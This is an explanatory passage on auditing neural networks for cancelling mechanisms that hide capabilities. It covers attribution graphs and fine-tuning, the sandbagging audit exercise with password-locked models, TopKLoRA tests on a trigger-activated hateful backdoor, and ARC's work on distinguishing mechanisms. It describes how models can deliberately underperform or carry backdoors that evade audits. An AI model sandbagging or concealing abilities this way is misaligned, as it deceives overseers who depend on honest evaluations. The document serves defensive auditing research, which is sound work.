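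VPD's test model is also tiny by current standards. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies a related method to Qwen-3-8B and recovers mechanisms in the IOI circuit. The method decomposes activations and weights together, and ties each part of the weights to the features it reads or writes. Its training objective measures how well the parts reproduce what happens at the weight matrix under study. This may suit an audit for offsets better than VPD's objective, which depends on the final output, where C's effect has already disappeared.

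### Graphs that show opposition

An *attribution graph* shows how the parts of a model influence one another on a particular prompt. *Circuit Tracing* developed such graphs for an 18-layer language model. It first replaced the MLPs with a *transcoder*, a more interpretable network trained to imitate them. The nodes of the graph are input tokens, active features of the transcoder and possible outputs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the value of an edge from a source to a target as

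edge = (activity of the source) × (weight from source to target)

An edge can be positive or negative. In the first invented network, C would have an edge of +3 to the score and M an edge of −3. A third edge would show that M reads C. The offset would therefore be visible on an ordinary prompt, without ablation.

The pruning that makes these graphs readable might remove the opposing effect. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* drops edges whose absolute value is below a threshold, regardless of sign. If M's effect were spread across thirty components, each with an edge of −0.1, a threshold of 0.25 would remove all thirty edges. The graph would then show C raising the score by 3 with nothing opposing it. An auditor could detect the missing effect by adding up the deleted edges, which would total −3.

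*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) applies circuit tracing to probes. It keeps the features that explain 80% of the effect on the final output, then the edges that explain 95% of what remains. If the calculation used absolute sizes and included only C and the thirty small components, it would keep C and 18 of the others. If it used each component's net effect through all its routes, C would count as zero and be dropped.

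Bushnaq and colleagues' graphs have a different weakness. To measure direct influence, they block gradients through every part except the source, then calculate

edge = (sensitivity of the target) × (activity of the source) × (importance of the source)

The last factor keeps unimportant parts out of the graph. If VPD gave C an importance of zero, every edge from C would also be zero, so an auditor looking for offsets should leave this factor out.

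One of their examples shows how much a small graph can omit. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched twice for the parts responsible, first requiring the prediction to survive damaging combinations of removals, then dropping that requirement. The stricter search kept 150 parts, while the looser one kept only six. Those six form two tidy routes. One carries the information that "princess" is female, and the other responds to the verb "lost" by favouring a pronoun.

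With only those six parts, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. But when the researchers restored the most damaging combination of other parts they found, it fell below 0.0005. The six parts can produce the answer but can't stop other routes from producing different ones. If a graph performs better than the model it describes, the auditor should suspect that the graph omits something that opposes the behaviour, as M opposes C.

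The 150-part graph wasn't complete either, since the same kind of attack lowered the probability to 0.443. For "The prince lost", the stricter search kept 160 parts, 95 of which were also in the graph for the princess. The looser search again found six. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with those six parts, the model predicted "his", which suggests the male pronoun is the default unless something counteracts it.

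Graphs built with transcoders also describe a substitute for the model rather than the model itself. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image generator, points out that a graph can be internally consistent and still mispredict the original model. It therefore ablates one feature at a time in the original model and compares the change in every other feature with the graph's prediction. This check relies on ablation, but it would work for C because removing C changes M's activity even when the final score stays the same.

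### Why retraining might break an offset

Fine-tuning can reveal a capability without the auditor knowing where it is. In the formula from the four-network comparison, the score on an ordinary input is

y = 5 + w − v

with w and v both equal to 3. The routes no longer cancel if training adjusts them separately. Increasing w by 0.5 raises the score by 0.5, and so does reducing v by 0.5. Together, these small changes bring the score to 6. Training that rewards a higher score would push both weights in the right direction from the first step.

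A dormant mechanism may be harder to reach through training, because weights that carry no signal on the training examples change little or not at all. In both cases, the auditor needs examples of the capability to train on. If performance improves, the auditor also has to decide whether training uncovered an existing ability or taught a new one.

Adding noise requires no examples. If random changes altered w and v independently by about 10% each, their difference would have a standard deviation of about 0.42 and would exceed a threshold of 0.25 more than half the time. If both routes had a strength of only 0.1, the difference would hardly change. Noise could therefore help distinguish large effects that cancel from small ones. But it would also disturb the rest of the model's contribution, so the auditor might have to ablate C in each noisy copy to see the change.

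Researchers have tried both approaches on password-locked models, where the password lets them confirm that the ability is still there. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few examples could recover locked abilities. That year, Tice and colleagues added random noise to the weights of models that were *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming. The noise sometimes improved these models' performance but tended to make ordinary models worse.

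### The sandbagging exercise

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods in an exercise involving researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to identify which ones were sandbagging with locked abilities, without seeing the original models they were made from. The blue team also had a small model that it knew to be benign for comparison.

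In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second, it had another 80 and could also train the models. The table gives its overall confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks unless given a password | 25% | 96% |
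| Oak | Underperformed only on a set of cybersecurity challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with odd habits such as double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign copy of a small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The team's confidence figures may be exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% confidence on a sandbagging model to win.

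Training on a single correct answer was the most successful method. It raised Cedar's performance above the level that the password unlocked, and the improvements across tasks roughly matched how much Cedar had been holding back. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's cybersecurity challenges. When the researchers did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, compared with only 13 from the password. So the training recovered the ability but would have overstated how much Oak was hiding.

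Benign models also improved, which made detection harder than recovery. One example raised Baobab's score on a difficult science test by 10 points, and the blue team still suspected that model. On tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% after seeing one winning game, because the opponent always played the same way.

The training example had to come from roughly the right task. Training Cedar on a science question improved its cybersecurity score by 17 points, but Oak barely improved on its cybersecurity challenges after training on other tasks. Training the models to stop refusing requests didn't recover either model's abilities. An auditor who doesn't know which capability to look for may therefore miss one that the model withholds only on a narrow task.

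Probes did better than the blue team realised. The team trained them to detect from a model's activations whether it had been told to make statements as an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tasks, and later analysis showed that they fell when the researchers supplied the password. But double negatives triggered the probes in Baobab and Oak, and Oak's probe scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it wasn't. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them.

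Noise was less useful. The researchers tried it after the exercise and divided each model's best accuracy under noise by its normal accuracy. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it was performing well. The difference was statistically significant, but the two groups overlapped too much to identify individual cases. For models that were merely instructed to underperform, the ratio was typically about 2.

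These results come from two sandbagging models in the main exercise, both based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and from one blue team. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons. We also can't tell from the exercise whether the locks worked by cancellation. The exercise is relevant to offsets because retraining can bring out a capability even when the auditor doesn't know how the model suppresses it.

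### Comparing a model with its earlier version

The blue team did not have the original models, but a developer normally would, and could look directly at what fine-tuning changed. In the earlier fine-tuning example, C's strength fell from 3 to 1.73 while M's rose from 1 to 1.73. Ablating C in the final model shows no effect, but subtracting the old weights from the new ones reveals both changes. Ablating C in the original model also shows a net effect of 2.

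Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying parameter decomposition to the difference between two sets of weights. This could help when the changes form a few recognisable parts. The method would probably be harder to use on a model like the DPO-trained Llama, in which the typical neuron's activity changed by less than 1%.

A comparison also reveals little about offsets that were present before fine-tuning. Ahmad and colleagues repeated their intervention on the base versions of all four models in the dose study and found that the later units responded the same way. Instruction training therefore doesn't seem to have created the offsets, and an auditor who looked only at what that training changed could easily miss them.

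### Fine-tuning that is easier to audit

Developers can make the comparison easier by restricting where fine-tuning happens. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) trains only small additions to the weights, called adapters. Removing the adapters restores the original model exactly, so if they acted as M and suppressed one of its abilities, that ability would return.

An ordinary LoRA adapter is still hard to interpret. It squeezes its input into a short list of numbers and then expands it again, but many different lists would produce the same result, so the individual numbers have no fixed meaning. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, change the calculation to

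adapter output ∝ B · TopK(ReLU(Ax))

Here x is the input to the adapter, A and B are trained matrices, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest. Each remaining number multiplies a fixed column of B, so we can describe a unit of the adapter by the condition that activates it and the vector it adds.

The researchers tested this design on three models with up to seven billion parameters. They trained each model to follow instructions normally but to give a fixed hateful response whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They then looked for a small group of adapter units that met two conditions. Removing the group had to stop the response on every test prompt, and keeping only that group had to preserve the response almost as well as the full adapter did.

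TopKLoRA produced smaller groups than ordinary LoRA in all 30 matched comparisons. For gemma-2-2b with adapters in nine layers, the typical group contained 7.4% of the units with TopKLoRA and 69.4% with ordinary LoRA. Across all three models, removing the TopKLoRA group stopped the response on at least 99.9% of new prompts.

To check for side effects, the researchers compared gemma-2-2b models after the removal with counterparts that had never learned the response. On a five-point scale for following instructions, the models with adapters in nine layers scored 3.06 and their counterparts 3.14. When the adapters were in a single layer, the scores were 1.66 and 2.76. Removing the response therefore harmed instruction following more when the change was concentrated in one layer.

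Another experiment produced something similar to the opposition between C and M. The researchers confined the hateful response to a chosen set of units during training, so they knew where it was. Removing the set stopped the response in all 11 models, but keeping only the set preserved it well enough in just two. Keeping only a smaller group of units from the set preserved it well enough in all 11. The response was almost fully present with the best 10 to 30 units and became less frequent as the researchers added more.

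Some units in the set must therefore suppress the response when the rest of the adapter is missing. Nobody designed them to do this. An auditor who knew exactly where the response was could still have misjudged it by testing the set as a whole. The full model gave the response whenever the trigger appeared, so this wasn't a concealed offset.

The search for these groups used pairs of prompts with and without the trigger, so an auditor who didn't know the trigger couldn't use it in this form. TopKLoRA might still help, because the auditor could list every unit that never became active during testing. That would narrow the search for dormant mechanisms, but the list would omit the units in an offset, which would be active, and everything in the original model.

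### Can two mechanisms always be told apart?

All these methods depend on the premise that different mechanisms leave differences an auditor can find with a reasonable amount of computation. The Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, questions this premise in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* The paper asks whether a system could produce the same output for two clearly different reasons, with no efficient way to tell which reason applies to a given input.

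Its main example is Fermat's test for prime numbers. The test divides aⁿ by n, where n is the number being tested and a is a smaller number chosen at random, and n passes if the remainder is a. Every prime passes, and almost every other number fails after a few tries. But a few composite numbers, called *Carmichael numbers*, pass for every choice of a.

The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each of which is one less than a prime factor of 561. ARC describes this as a test that should detect factors but fails because of "a ton of cancellation".

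A better test can tell the two cases apart by examining an intermediate step. With a = 2, the remainder of 2¹⁴⁰ divided by 561 is 67, and the remainder of its square, 2²⁸⁰, is 1. So 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. For an odd prime n, the only square roots of 1 modulo n are 1 and n − 1, so 561 can't be prime. The difference doesn't show in the final result of Fermat's test, just as C doesn't show in the score.

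ARC would like to show that something similar is always possible. The author knew of no example with two clearly different mechanisms and no known efficient way to distinguish them. But a claim about every possible computation is very strong, and failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence for it, especially when nobody has defined "different mechanisms" precisely. The author put the chance that a suitable version is true at about 20%. (ARC's purpose is to tell whether an AI predicts good-looking results because things will go well or because someone will tamper with the sensors, so the version would have to be strong enough for that.)

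A way to distinguish two mechanisms may exist but be much harder to find than the mechanisms themselves. Mathematicians knew Fermat's test long before they had an efficient test that separates primes from Carmichael numbers. Similarly, training might produce a mechanism in a neural network that the auditor has no practical method for recognising.

An auditor who has identified both C and M can separate their effects with path patching, so C and M aren't a hard case in this sense. The case would be hard if the network had no separate parts for the two routes. Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, certain kinds of model can contain planted backdoors that no efficient test will detect.

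But an auditor may not always need to tell the mechanisms apart. Training on one correct answer restored Cedar's performance even though the auditors didn't know how Cedar had been suppressing it.
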